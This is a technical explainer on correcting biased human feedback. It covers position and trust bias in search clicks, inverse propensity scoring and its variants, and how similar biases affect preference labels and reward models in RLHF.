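# Learning from biased human feedback: correcting clicks in ranking and preference labels in RLHF

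## How do clicks and preference labels become a training objective?

Learning from human feedback means training a system on records of how people responded to its output. Search engines learn from clicks, and chatbots learn from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Engineers turn these records into a training objective, a quantity that an algorithm raises or lowers by adjusting the system. But the records depend on more than the quality of what people saw. A searcher cannot click on a result she never scrolled down to, and someone comparing two answers may pick the longer one because it looks thorough.

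### Learning to rank

A search engine receives a query and has to put documents in order. In learning to rank, engineers fit a scoring function, which takes a query $x$ and a document $y$ and returns a number, and the engine sorts the documents by that number. Fitting it requires examples whose relevance $\mathrm{rel}(x,y)$ someone has already established, and a metric that grades a whole ordering. A common choice is discounted cumulative gain (DCG):

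$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\mathrm{rel}(x, y_k)}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

Here $y_k$ is the document in position $k$. A relevant document adds 1 to the total if it is ranked first, 1/2 if it is third and 1/3 if it is seventh. Researchers often divide the total by the DCG of the best possible ordering, so that a perfect ranking scores 1. The discount reflects people's habit of reading from the top, which also distorts their clicks.

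Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, set out how such a metric becomes an objective. Each ranking incurs a loss $\Delta$, for instance its negative DCG. The engineer would like a system $S$ with the lowest average loss over all the queries users will ever send, cannot compute that, and minimises the average over a sample of $n$ queries instead:

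$$\hat{R}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta\big(S(x_i) \mid x_i\big)$$

All of this depends on the relevances. The traditional way to get them is to pay expert assessors, which is affordable for web search but often impossible elsewhere. For example, nobody can hire strangers to grade the results of a search through one person's own files. Joachims and colleagues point out other defects in expert grades. Assessors judge only a pool of promising documents, and documents outside it count as irrelevant. Assessors also see the query without knowing who typed it, so someone grading results for "mercury" has to guess how many searchers meant the planet and how many meant the metal.

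Clicks avoid most of this. They cost almost nothing, they arrive continuously, and each one comes from a person who knew what she was looking for. They are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that a system records in passing, as opposed to a judgement someone was asked for. The simplest way to use them is to let a click stand for relevance. If the loss is the sum of the ranks of the relevant documents (a plainer measure than DCG, and the one Joachims and colleagues work with), the objective becomes

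$$\hat{R}_{\text{naive}}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{y\,:\,c_i(y)=1} \mathrm{rank}\big(y \mid S(x_i)\big)$$

where $c_i(y)=1$ if the user clicked on $y$. The algorithm lowers this sum by moving clicked documents up. A model trained like this, on recorded feedback as if it were unbiased, is a naive learner. Its weakness is easy to state: moving a result higher at once makes people more likely to click on it, even when it has nothing to do with the query, as *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* reports from earlier experiments. The naive objective therefore rewards a new ranking partly for resembling the old one.

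*Query Chains* makes the more general point that a click depends on the order and quality of the surrounding results, so it is doubtful as an absolute judgment of one document. One response is to read clicks as comparisons. If a user skips the first two results and clicks the third, she presumably preferred the third to both. These inferences are fairly accurate, but each one places a lower result above a higher one. Reversing the whole list therefore satisfies them all, and Joachims and colleagues note that algorithms trained on such pairs tend to reverse the ranking unless someone adds further rules to prevent it.

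### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

After its main training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant with procedures such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from comparisons between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the recipe OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as the standard one.

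Engineers first use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate example answers, about ten thousand in the standard recipe. Then they take a new set of prompts (InstructGPT used 33,000), sample two or more answers to each from the fine-tuned model, and ask annotators which answer they prefer. Much of the method's appeal is that annotators don't need to be able to write a good answer themselves, because recognizing one is easier than writing one.

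The comparisons go into a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. To get from "A beat B" to a score for each, engineers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It holds that the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

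$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ under which the recorded choices are most probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

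where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_l$ the one she rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on image generators that covers the same technique, describes the effect of this loss: training adjusts the reward model until its predicted win probabilities match the win rates in the data. It matches them whatever produced them. Suppose that annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers three times out of four. A reward model able to detect length will learn a gap of $\log 3$, about 1.1 points, in favour of the longer one.

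In the last step the language model generates answers to further prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Left unchecked it would drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the objective includes a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

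Here $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first distribution over answers has moved from the second, and a larger $\beta$ keeps them closer together. (Some authors write the inverse of $\beta$, which makes "larger" mean the opposite.) The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

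So the ideal trained model gives each answer its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this solution to express the reward in terms of the ratio $\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Substituting that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss lets engineers train the language model directly on the comparisons. This removes the need for a separate reward model, but training still relies on the preference labels and is still affected by any flaws in them.

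Developers rely less on RLHF than they did in 2022. They now also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, and they get many of their preference labels from language models. According to Lambert, developers still use preference training to control style and other qualities that are hard to test formally, and leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive asset. Some collect it from ordinary users by showing them two answers side by side or putting a thumbs-up button under an answer.

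### What the two records share

A click and a preference label look different, yet the same events have to happen before either one exists. A system must show the item. A person must notice it, or bother to answer. And the person must respond favourably. If $k$ stands for the way the system presents item $y$ (its place in a list, or its side of the screen in a comparison), then

$$P(y \text{ shown at } k \text{ and favoured} \mid x) \;=\; \pi_0(y,k \mid x)\;\cdot\; q(x,y,k)\;\cdot\; a(x,y,k)$$

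The factor $\pi_0$ is the chance that the system shows $y$ at $k$, $q$ is the chance that someone then notices it or answers, and $a$ is the chance that this person favours it. In a comparison, $a$ also depends on the rival answer. Quality should affect only $a$, but other things affect $a$ too.

A policy is the rule or model that chooses what to show, such as a ranker's ordering or a language model's distribution over answers. The logging policy, $\pi_0$ above, is the one that was running when the feedback was collected. Learning is off-policy when the data come from one policy and the engineer wants to evaluate or improve another. This is the normal case, because training is meant to change the policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that in standard RLHF the comparisons match the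 model in training only at the first update, because the annotators judged answers from the fine-tuned model and each further update moves the language model away from it. Practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely, and Lambert notes that they apply it to preference data from the same family of models. The factor $q$ is the propensity, the probability that a person notices an item, or that an answer can draw a response, given how the system presents it.

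### Noise and bias

People misclick, and tired annotators press the wrong button. If these errors affect all items equally, they are noise and average out with more data. Bias consistently pushes the feedback in one direction, so collecting more data makes the skewed result look better supported.

An invented example shows how noise differs from bias. Document A would satisfy 40 per cent of the people who search for something, and document B 60 per cent. The engine puts A first, where 90 per cent of users notice it, and B fifth, where 30 per cent do. If users click on whatever they notice and find satisfying, they click on A in 36 per cent of searches ($0.9 \times 0.4$) and on B in 18 per cent ($0.3 \times 0.6$). After twenty searches, there is about one chance in fifteen that B, the better document, has more clicks through luck. After two thousand searches that chance is practically zero,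 so the log almost certainly shows more clicks for the worse document. If users had noticed both documents equally often, the same extra data would almost certainly have shown more clicks for B.

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. If the only available judge systematically favours long answers, collecting more of its judgments makes the biased estimate more precise but never recovers the true effect. The true effect is not identifiable in this case, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would leave several values equally possible.

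It is not always obvious which disagreements between annotators count as noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that two reasonable annotators may differ, yet standard RLHF treats conflicting labels as noisy measurements of a single correct answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When annotators hold different values, collecting more labels gives a more precise average of those values, but statistics cannot determine whether anyone wants that average.

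### Where bias enters

Bias can enter through each factor of the product above, and the remedy depends on which one.

The logged data also depend on what the system chose to show. Frauen and colleagues describe a service that sends hard questions to a large model and easy ones to a small model. In the logs the large model may look worse, because it faced harder questions. Preference data have a subtler version of the problem. Halpern and colleagues restate a theorem that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by how often each would beat an opponent drawn at random from the pool of sampled answers. The ranking can therefore change with the composition of the pool. Suppose that of ten annotators five rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, four rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Six of the ten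 prefer A to B. If the pool is 45 per cent A, 45 per cent B and 10 per cent C, A wins 54.5 per cent of its comparisons and B 49.5 per cent (counting an answer against itself as a tie), so A gets the higher reward. If the pool is instead 20 per cent A, 20 per cent B and 60 per cent C, B wins 72 per cent and A 52 per cent, so B gets the higher reward even though the annotators' preferences are the same. Engineers who know how the logging policy chose what to show can reweight the data towards the mix they want, or they can vary what the system shows, but no calculation can supply a response to an item that the system never showed.

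Missing feedback is a separate problem. A missing click may mean that the user rejected the result or that she never saw it, and the log does not show which. Paid annotators answer most of what they receive, so this problem is milder in laboratory RLHF. It is more serious when companies rely on volunteers, and Frauen and colleagues mention that raters may skip difficult or lengthy examples. The usual remedy is inverse propensity scoring, which estimates the probability of observing each signal (its propensity) and divides the observed signal by it, so that a click in a rarely noticed position counts for more. This works only if every relevant item had some chance of being noticed.

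Both of these are selection bias, in which some items are more likely than others to appear in the record. The responses themselves can also be biased. A searcher may click on a result because the engine put it first. An annotator may reward an answer for its length or for agreeing with her own opinion, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of rewarding confidence in a wrong answer. Content bias is a preference for a feature of the answer beyond what that feature adds to quality. Reweighting by how often people saw or answered each item does not remove it, because even a complete and evenly collected dataset would contain the same bias. Correcting it requires information from outside the record, either a set of labels that we have reason to trust more or an assumption about which features should not count.

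## What makes clicks a biased record of relevance?

A search log records which results a user clicked on but not which ones she looked at. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked people's eyes while they searched. They asked 34 undergraduates at Cornell University to answer the same ten questions using Google. For half of the questions, the students had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan. For the rest, they had to find a fact, such as the name of the researcher who discovered the first modern antibiotic. A camera tracked each student's gaze, producing usable recordings for 29 of them, and a server between the students and Google saved every results page and every click.

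### Where people look and where they click

On average the students read from top to bottom. Their attention fell after the second result and dropped again after about the sixth, where most of them had to scroll. They looked at the top two results almost equally often, but clicked on the first far more often than the second.

Google usually puts the better result first, so the students may simply have been choosing well. To find out, the researchers recruited another 22 students and altered what some of them saw. One group got Google's own order, another got the top two results swapped, and a third got the whole list in reverse. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges then ranked the result summaries by how promising they looked. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, give the counts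 for searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results:

| Order shown | Summary the judges preferred | Clicks on the top result only | Clicks on the second result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | Top | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Google's | Neither | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | Top | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |
| Swapped | Neither | 11 | 3 |

If only quality mattered, students would pick the better summary equally often in either position. With Google's order, they picked it 19 times out of 20 when it was on top and 2 times out of 7 when it was second. With the swapped order, they picked it 15 times out of 16 when it was on top and 7 times out of 17 when it was second. If position had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand in each case. When the judges considered the two summaries equally good,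 students picked the top one 20 times out of 24.

These numbers are small, and the significance tests treat every results page as independent although each student contributed many. The effect is still large enough to leave little doubt that it exists, but its cause is less clear. In 2005 Joachims and colleagues concluded that the students trusted Google to put the best result first, but in their 2007 article they only conjectured this. Students might also have clicked on an acceptable top result before reading further. The eye-tracking data are consistent with this, because students who clicked on the top result had looked at the second one beforehand only 57 per cent of the time.

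The clicks were still informative. When the researchers reversed the list, students looked further down the page, and the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. The results they clicked were also worse on average. In the judges' ranking of the summaries, where 1 is best, the average clicked result ranked 2.10 on normal pages and 2.45 on reversed ones. Joachims and colleagues call this quality-of-context bias. A mediocre document can be clicked on a poor page and skipped on a good one, so its clicks depend partly on the results around it.

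### Two models of a searcher

Search engines cannot track the eyes of their users, so researchers infer attention from clicks, using a model of how people read a page. The simplest is the position-based model, which Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, write as

$$P(\text{click on } d \text{ at rank } k) = \theta_k \cdot \gamma_d$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the probability that a user examines the result at rank $k$, and $\gamma_d$ is the probability that document $d$ is relevant to that user. The model assumes that users click on a result exactly when they have examined it and find it relevant, that examination depends only on rank, and that relevance does not depend on rank. If $\theta_k$ is known, dividing document $d$'s click rate at rank $k$ by $\theta_k$ gives $\gamma_d$.

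The cascade model describes a person who starts at the top, judges each result before moving to the next, and leaves as soon as she clicks. She reaches rank $k$ only if she has rejected everything above it:

$$P(\text{click at rank } k) = \gamma_{d_k} \prod_{j<k} \big(1-\gamma_{d_j}\big)$$

The two models differ on whether the documents ranked above a result affect how often it is clicked. If a document relevant to 60 per cent of searchers is in second place, and 80 per cent of people examine that place, the position-based model predicts clicks in 48 per cent of searches, whatever document is ranked first. The cascade model predicts 36 per cent if the first document satisfies 40 per cent of searchers, and 6 per cent if it satisfies 90 per cent.

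Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested such explanations by altering the rankings of a major search engine. They swapped neighbouring results to compare clicks on the same document in two positions, so a change in the click rate could not come from a change in the document. The four hypotheses were that position has no effect, that some users click on the top result indiscriminately, that attention fades with rank, and that users follow the cascade model. The cascade model best explained the clicks near the top of the page. Further down, according to the blog post *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data* (2007), the model with no position effect seemed most accurate. The researchers suggested that people take the first good-looking result near the top if there is one, and otherwise scan the whole list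 before choosing.

So the position-based model did poorly in an early and direct test. Researchers kept using it because it needs only one number per rank, and Joachims and colleagues chose it in 2016 for its simplicity while noting that more elaborate models could take its place. The cascade model has problems of its own. It allows only one click per search, and people's eyes do not follow it strictly. In the Cornell study, students who clicked on the third result had already looked at the fourth 48 per cent of the time, and the tracker recorded no look at the first in 26 per cent of cases. (Some of those gaps are measurement error, since the tracker also missed a few looks at the very result a student clicked on.)

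Later models let examination depend on the distance from the previous click as well as on rank. That helps with multiple clicks but raises a subtler difficulty, which *User browsing models* identifies in search advertising. A person's clicks on the ads higher up the page change the odds that she will click on the next one. A substantial part of this change reflects relevance, though earlier researchers had attributed all of it to attention. For instance, someone who searches for a camera by name may want to buy one or may want the manual, and a click on one ad suggests that the other ads are relevant to her too. A model that attributes the whole change to attention misestimates both attention and relevance.

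Page design also affects clicks. In *Cross-Positional Attention for Debiasing Clicks*, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues argue that simple position-based and sequential models cannot capture complex behaviour and transfer poorly to modern interfaces. A grid of pictures, for example, has no obvious reading order. *CLAX* (2025), a software library for fitting click models to very large logs, lets engineers train a mixture of models instead of relying on a single account of how people search.

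### Clicks that should not have happened, and clicks that could not

Position bias hides approval that a user would have given if she had looked. Trust bias, the tendency to click on a highly ranked result because the system put it there, adds approval that the document did not earn. Vardasbi and colleagues describe a model that separates a document's real relevance from the relevance a user perceives:

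$$P(\text{click on } d \text{ at rank } k) = \theta_k\big[\epsilon_k^{+}\,\gamma_d + \epsilon_k^{-}(1-\gamma_d)\big]$$

A user who examines a relevant document at rank $k$ perceives it as relevant with probability $\epsilon_k^{+}$, and wrongly perceives an irrelevant one as relevant with probability $\epsilon_k^{-}$. Users' trust in the ranking makes these mistakes more common near the top. Suppose everyone examines the top result and $\epsilon_1^{-}$ is 0.2. An irrelevant document placed there gets clicks in 20 per cent of searches. At rank five, if 30 per cent of users look and $\epsilon_5^{-}$ is 0.05, the same document gets clicks in 1.5 per cent. Dividing by the examination probability still leaves 20 per cent at the top and 5 per cent at rank five, when both should be zero, so the correction has to subtract expected mistakes as well as reweight. Vardasbi and colleagues report that,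 in earlier work by Agarwal and others, a model with trust bias matched observed clicks better than one with position bias alone.

People can also make mistakes unrelated to rank. A searcher decides whether to click after reading a title and a short extract, so clicks reflect how attractive the summary was. To measure how much this matters, Joachims and colleagues compared clicks with two sets of judgements, one of the summaries and one of the pages behind them. They used the rule that a clicked result is better than any unclicked result above it. In the second phase of the study, the rule agreed with the judges 83 per cent of the time on summaries and 78 per cent on pages. The gap is small and not statistically significant, but most of the other rules they tried showed a similar drop. The students in the study were looking for simple facts and known pages in a list that Google had already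 filtered, and nobody was writing summaries to attract their clicks. A site that earns money from visits has a reason to write such summaries, which could widen the gap.

Selection bias is most severe at the end of the list. An engine may have thousands of candidate documents and show only ten. The others get no clicks, whether they are excellent or useless. Reweighting clicks cannot correct for this, and neither can reading clicks as comparisons, because that only compares results the user saw.

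The 2007 article describes a partial workaround for this. If someone searches for "oed", clicks on nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks on a result, that click is some evidence that the result also suits "oed". In the second phase, about 40 per cent of queries received no clicks, so there were many chances to use the method. Joachims and colleagues assumed that a result clicked after a failed query was better than the failed query's top two results, and the judges agreed 84 per cent of the time. The method yields no evidence if the user gives up before finding a result to click on.

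### How the old ranking confirms itself

In the earlier example, the engine shows document A first and the better document B fifth, and A gets clicks in 36 per cent of searches against 18 per cent for B. A naive learner therefore keeps A above B, and retraining on the next month's similar log produces the same ranking. If the engine had started with B first and A fifth, B would have got clicks in 54 per cent of searches and A in 12 per cent, so that order would also have persisted. Only 30 per cent of people notice a result in fifth place, so B could not overtake A from there even if it satisfied every searcher who noticed it.

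In a real list, a better document can sometimes climb one place at a time. The students in the Cornell study gave the sixth to tenth results fairly equal attention, so a better document there could overtake the one just above it. Moving from second place to first is harder. On the Cornell pages where the judges preferred the second summary, students clicked on the top result alone 15 times and on the second alone 9 times, so ranking by clicks would have kept the worse result first. The loop mostly preserves errors small enough for users to tolerate. Extremely bad rankings are less stable because people look further down the list when the top results are poor, as they did with the reversed lists.

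The same circularity can make a method look better than it is. Joachims and colleagues tested the rule that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it. In the first phase, the judges agreed with the rule 84 per cent of the time. But the rule always favours the higher result, and Google's order was already fairly good. A user who blindly clicked the top link every time would have produced preferences that were 62 per cent correct. When the researchers reversed the lists, the rule's accuracy was 70 per cent.

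Modern rankers spread the error further because they learn from document features rather than from separate click counts for each document. If the old ranker favoured pages from large sites, those pages have more clicks, and the new ranker learns that large sites are relevant, even for queries nobody has typed before. Karra Taniskidou, Zhao and Murray, in *nudging neural click prediction models to pay attention to position*, describe position bias as self-reinforcing and say that it lowers the quality of recommendations immediately and in the long run. Telling the model where each item appeared does not fully solve the problem, because the old ranker put certain kinds of item in high positions, and a neural network can credit the extra clicks to the kind of item instead of the position. The paper uses synthetic data to show how hard this is to control, and proposes training the network to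 explain as much as it can by position.

### When a noticed click still misleads

All of these corrections are meant to estimate what people would click on if they noticed every item and judged it without regard to rank, which may not be what they want. Joachims and colleagues base their interpretation of clicks on the economic theory of revealed preference, in which a shopper's choices reveal how much she values the options. The theory is less convincing for clickbait, which people find hard to resist and often regret opening.

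In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a mathematical model of people with inconsistent preferences, whose choices in the moment can differ from what they want on reflection. The platform in the model wants to make its users better off but sees only their engagement, such as how long they stay. Users can spend long sessions on the platform and get very little from them. The platform can also make a series of changes that steadily raise engagement until people abruptly quit. Some changes to the content increase both engagement and welfare, while others increase engagement and make users worse off. The argument is theoretical and does not measure how often either case occurs, but it shows that a platform with good intentions and plenty of behavioural data may still fail to serve its users.

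Correcting for position cannot help with clickbait, because the problem remains even when everyone notices every result. Suppose that, of the people who notice a clickbait headline, 50 per cent click on it and 10 per cent are glad they did, while for a sober headline the figures are 30 per cent and 25 per cent. A perfect correction for position recovers the click rates of 50 per cent and 30 per cent, so the ranker puts the clickbait first. If the old ranker had put the clickbait at the bottom of the page, the correction would promote it.

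Engineers can look at what people do after they click, but the evidence that this indicates relevance is mixed. Joachims and colleagues cite research in which reading time indicated interest in news stories, and a study of search in which it did not indicate relevance because it varied with the person and the task. People can also spend an hour on something they wish they had not opened, so someone has to ask them whether they were glad they clicked.

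## How does reweighting recover relevance from clicks?

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) includes the division by examination probabilities in the training objective. It needs those probabilities as inputs, so engineers have to measure them separately.

### Why the weights cancel the bias

In the position-based model, let $e_i(y)=1$ if the user in search $i$ examines document $y$, and $r_i(y)=1$ if the document is relevant to her. A click requires both, so $c_i(y)=e_i(y)\,r_i(y)$, and $\theta_k$ is again the probability that she examines position $k$. The naive objective adds up the ranks of the clicked documents. In their 2016 paper, Joachims and colleagues divide each term by the examination probability of the position where the click happened:

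$$\hat{R}_{\text{IPS}}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{y} \frac{c_i(y)}{\theta_{k_i(y)}}\;\mathrm{rank}\big(y \mid S(x_i)\big)$$

Here $k_i(y)$ is the position where the old system showed $y$, and $\mathrm{rank}(y \mid S(x_i))$ is the position where the new system $S$ would put it. A click at a position where 40 per cent of people look counts 2.5 times as much as a click at one where everybody looks.

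To check that the weights do their job, take a single search. The user's needs are fixed, and chance only affects which documents she looks at. Averaging over that chance gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{y} \frac{c(y)}{\theta_{k(y)}}\;\mathrm{rank}(y)\Big]
&= \sum_{y} \frac{\mathbb{E}[e(y)]\;r(y)\,\mathrm{rank}(y)}{\theta_{k(y)}} && \text{because } c = e\cdot r \text{ and only } e \text{ is random}\\
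&= \sum_{y} \frac{\theta_{k(y)}\;r(y)\,\mathrm{rank}(y)}{\theta_{k(y)}} && \text{the average of } e \text{ is its probability}\\
&= \sum_{y} r(y)\,\mathrm{rank}(y) && \text{the probabilities cancel}
\end{aligned}$$

The result is the loss the engineer would calculate if she knew which documents were relevant to this user. Without the division, each relevant document's contribution would still be multiplied by $\theta_{k(y)}$, and documents that people seldom see would hardly count. The cancellation works for any new system $S$ because $\theta$ depends only on where the old system put the document.

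Reweighting recovers relevance only under two conditions. The user must have some chance of noticing every relevant document, because a document that is never noticed gets no clicks to weight. That chance must also depend only on things the engineer can observe, such as position. If relevant documents stand out for some other reason, $\theta_k$ is lower than their actual chance of being noticed, so the two no longer cancel.

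Documents without clicks drop out of the sum, so IPS doesn't require knowing whether the user saw them. It also works when no query occurs twice. Older methods used a click model to estimate how relevant each document was to each query, which requires many repetitions of the same query. Such repetitions are rare when people search their own files. With IPS, every click is a separate training example with its own weight, and the ranker learns from document features that recur across queries.

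### A worked example

Suppose document A is relevant to half of searchers, and everyone examines it. Document B is relevant to 80 per cent, but only 40 per cent examine its position. Over 1,000 impressions each, A gets about 500 clicks and B about 320 ($1{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 0.8$), so a learner that ranks by raw clicks puts A first. Dividing each document's clicks by its impressions times its propensity gives $500/1{,}000 = 0.5$ for A and $320/400 = 0.8$ for B. These are the true relevance rates, and they put B first.

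Now suppose the engineer believes 70 per cent of people examine B's position. Her estimate for B falls to $320/700 = 0.46, and A ranks first again. In this example, she gets the order right as long as she puts this share below 64 per cent. Collecting more clicks would not reveal the mistake, because her estimate would just settle closer to 0.46.

If she instead believes that only 20 per cent examine B, her estimate is 1.6, which is impossible for a probability and would rank B above better documents. Overestimating the share who examine B leaves part of the original bias in place, but the resulting estimate of 0.46 is still closer to the truth than the uncorrected 0.32. Joachims and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they deliberately gave their algorithm wrong propensities in simulations. Overestimating small propensities still worked better than ignoring the bias, while underestimating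 them could do harm.

### The price in variance, and clipping

The weights also magnify luck. For a document with relevance $\gamma$ in a position with examination probability $\theta$, the standard error of the IPS estimate after $n$ impressions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\theta} - \gamma^2\Big)}$$

The standard error for B is about 0.04, which is small compared with the 0.3 gap between the two documents. If only 5 per cent of people examined B, it would get about 40 clicks instead of 320, each with a weight of 20, and the standard error would rise to about 0.12. The engineer would then need more than 11,000 impressions to match the earlier precision. With only 100 impressions at the same examination rate, B would get two clicks or fewer nearly a quarter of the time, making its estimate 0.4 or less. Estimates from many such logs would still average to the right value, but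 the engineer has only one log.

The usual remedy is clipping, which divides by $\max(\theta, \tau)$ instead of $\theta$ for a chosen threshold $\tau$, so that no click can weigh more than $1/\tau$. With 5 per cent examination and $\tau = 0.1$, the largest weight falls from 20 to 10 and B's standard error halves to about 0.06. But the average estimate also halves, from 0.8 to 0.4, which puts B below A. Clipping helps when data are scarce, giving a smaller root-mean-square error below about 70 impressions. At 1,000 impressions, that error is about 0.40 with clipping and 0.12 without. Setting $\tau = 1$ gives every click the same weight, which makes IPS identical to the naive method.

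Joachims and colleagues saw this trade-off in simulations based on Yahoo queries with expert relevance grades. Their simulated users examined the tenth result 10 per cent of the time, and about a third of clicks were on irrelevant documents. As the log grew, the IPS ranker's performance approached that of a ranker trained directly on the grades, while the naive ranker hardly improved. On small logs the naive ranker did better than IPS, but clipping removed much of the difference. IPS used the exact propensities in these simulations, and no real log contains them.

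Oosterhuis (2022) remarks in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* that nobody has found a way to reduce the variance of IPS on an existing log without adding bias. Researchers therefore often prove that a method is unbiased but run a biased version of it. Some let $\tau$ shrink as the log grows, so that the bias eventually disappears.

### When users click on the wrong things

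A larger weight can stand in for missing clicks, but trust bias adds clicks, and those have to come off again. In the model that Vardasbi and colleagues use, $\epsilon_k^+$ and $\epsilon_k^-$ are the chances of a click at rank $k$ once a user has examined a relevant or an irrelevant document. Collecting the terms of that model gives a click rate of

$$\alpha_k\,\gamma + \beta_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \theta_k(\epsilon_k^{+} - \epsilon_k^{-}), \qquad \beta_k = \theta_k\,\epsilon_k^{-}$$

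This is an affine function of relevance, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero. The intercept $\beta_k$ is the rate at which a completely irrelevant document gets clicks at that rank. To recover relevance, the engineer subtracts the intercept and divides by the slope:

$$\hat{\gamma} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i - \beta_{k_i}}{\alpha_{k_i}}$$

In the earlier example of trust bias, everyone examines the top document, and 20 per cent click on it even when it is irrelevant. If users always click on a relevant document once they examine it, $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.8 at the top. Each click there counts as $(1-0.2)/0.8 = 1$, and each impression without a click counts as $-0.2/0.8 = -0.25$. An irrelevant document shown 100 times at the top gets 20 clicks on average, which add 20 to its score, and the 80 other impressions subtract 20. The negative scores thus cancel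 the clicks that the document gets only because of its position.

The engineer generally can't get the same result by choosing better weights and skipping the subtraction. She would need one divisor for the top position and another for the fifth, chosen so that equally relevant documents get equal scores in both. Two irrelevant documents get clicks in 20 per cent of searches at the top and 1.5 per cent in fifth place, so the top divisor has to be 13.3 times the other. Two documents that suit everybody get clicks in 100 per cent and 30 per cent, so it has to be only 3.3 times the other. The right ratio therefore depends on the relevance she is trying to find. Vardasbi and colleagues use this argument to prove that no IPS estimator can correct for trust bias unless $\epsilon^{+}$ and $\epsilon^{-}$ change by the same factor from one rank to the next, which is unlikely. The proof also covers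 an earlier method that Agarwal and others designed for trust bias, because that method only multiplies clicks by a number.

Mistaken clicks cause this problem only when they are more common at some ranks than at others. If they are equally common at every rank, IPS overstates the relevance of every irrelevant document by the same amount, and Joachims and colleagues show that the best ranking remains the best.

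In simulations, Vardasbi and colleagues found that the affine correction beat IPS and Agarwal's method once the log held more than a million clicks. When position bias was mild, it came close to a ranker trained on the true relevances. When the bias was severe, with users examining the tenth result only 1 per cent of the time, it was still improving at eight million clicks. On small logs it matched the alternatives or did slightly worse. The correction also worked reasonably well when the researchers estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the same clicks. Their estimates of $\alpha$ were often inaccurate, but this had little effect on the rankings. This makes sense because multiplying every $\alpha$ by the same constant leaves the order of documents unchanged, while the same error in $\beta$ can change it.

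### Documents that miss the page

Ordinary IPS cannot help a document that the engine leaves off the page. If the engine varies its rankings, however, a document missing from one page may appear on another. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings*, use this variation. They average the examination probability over all the rankings $R$ that the logging policy $\pi_0$ might have shown:

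$$P(\text{user examines } d \mid \pi_0) = \sum_{R} \pi_0(R)\; P(\text{user examines } d \mid R)$$

Suppose the engine includes a document in 10 per cent of its pages, always in a position that 40 per cent of people examine, and the document is relevant to 80 per cent of searchers. In 1,000 searches it gets about 32 clicks. Ordinary IPS divides by 0.4, the probability that the document was examined on the page where it was clicked, and estimates a relevance of 0.08. The policy-aware weight divides by $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ and gives 0.8. The ordinary weight corrects for people who overlooked the document when it was shown, but not for the 900 searches in which it wasn't shown.

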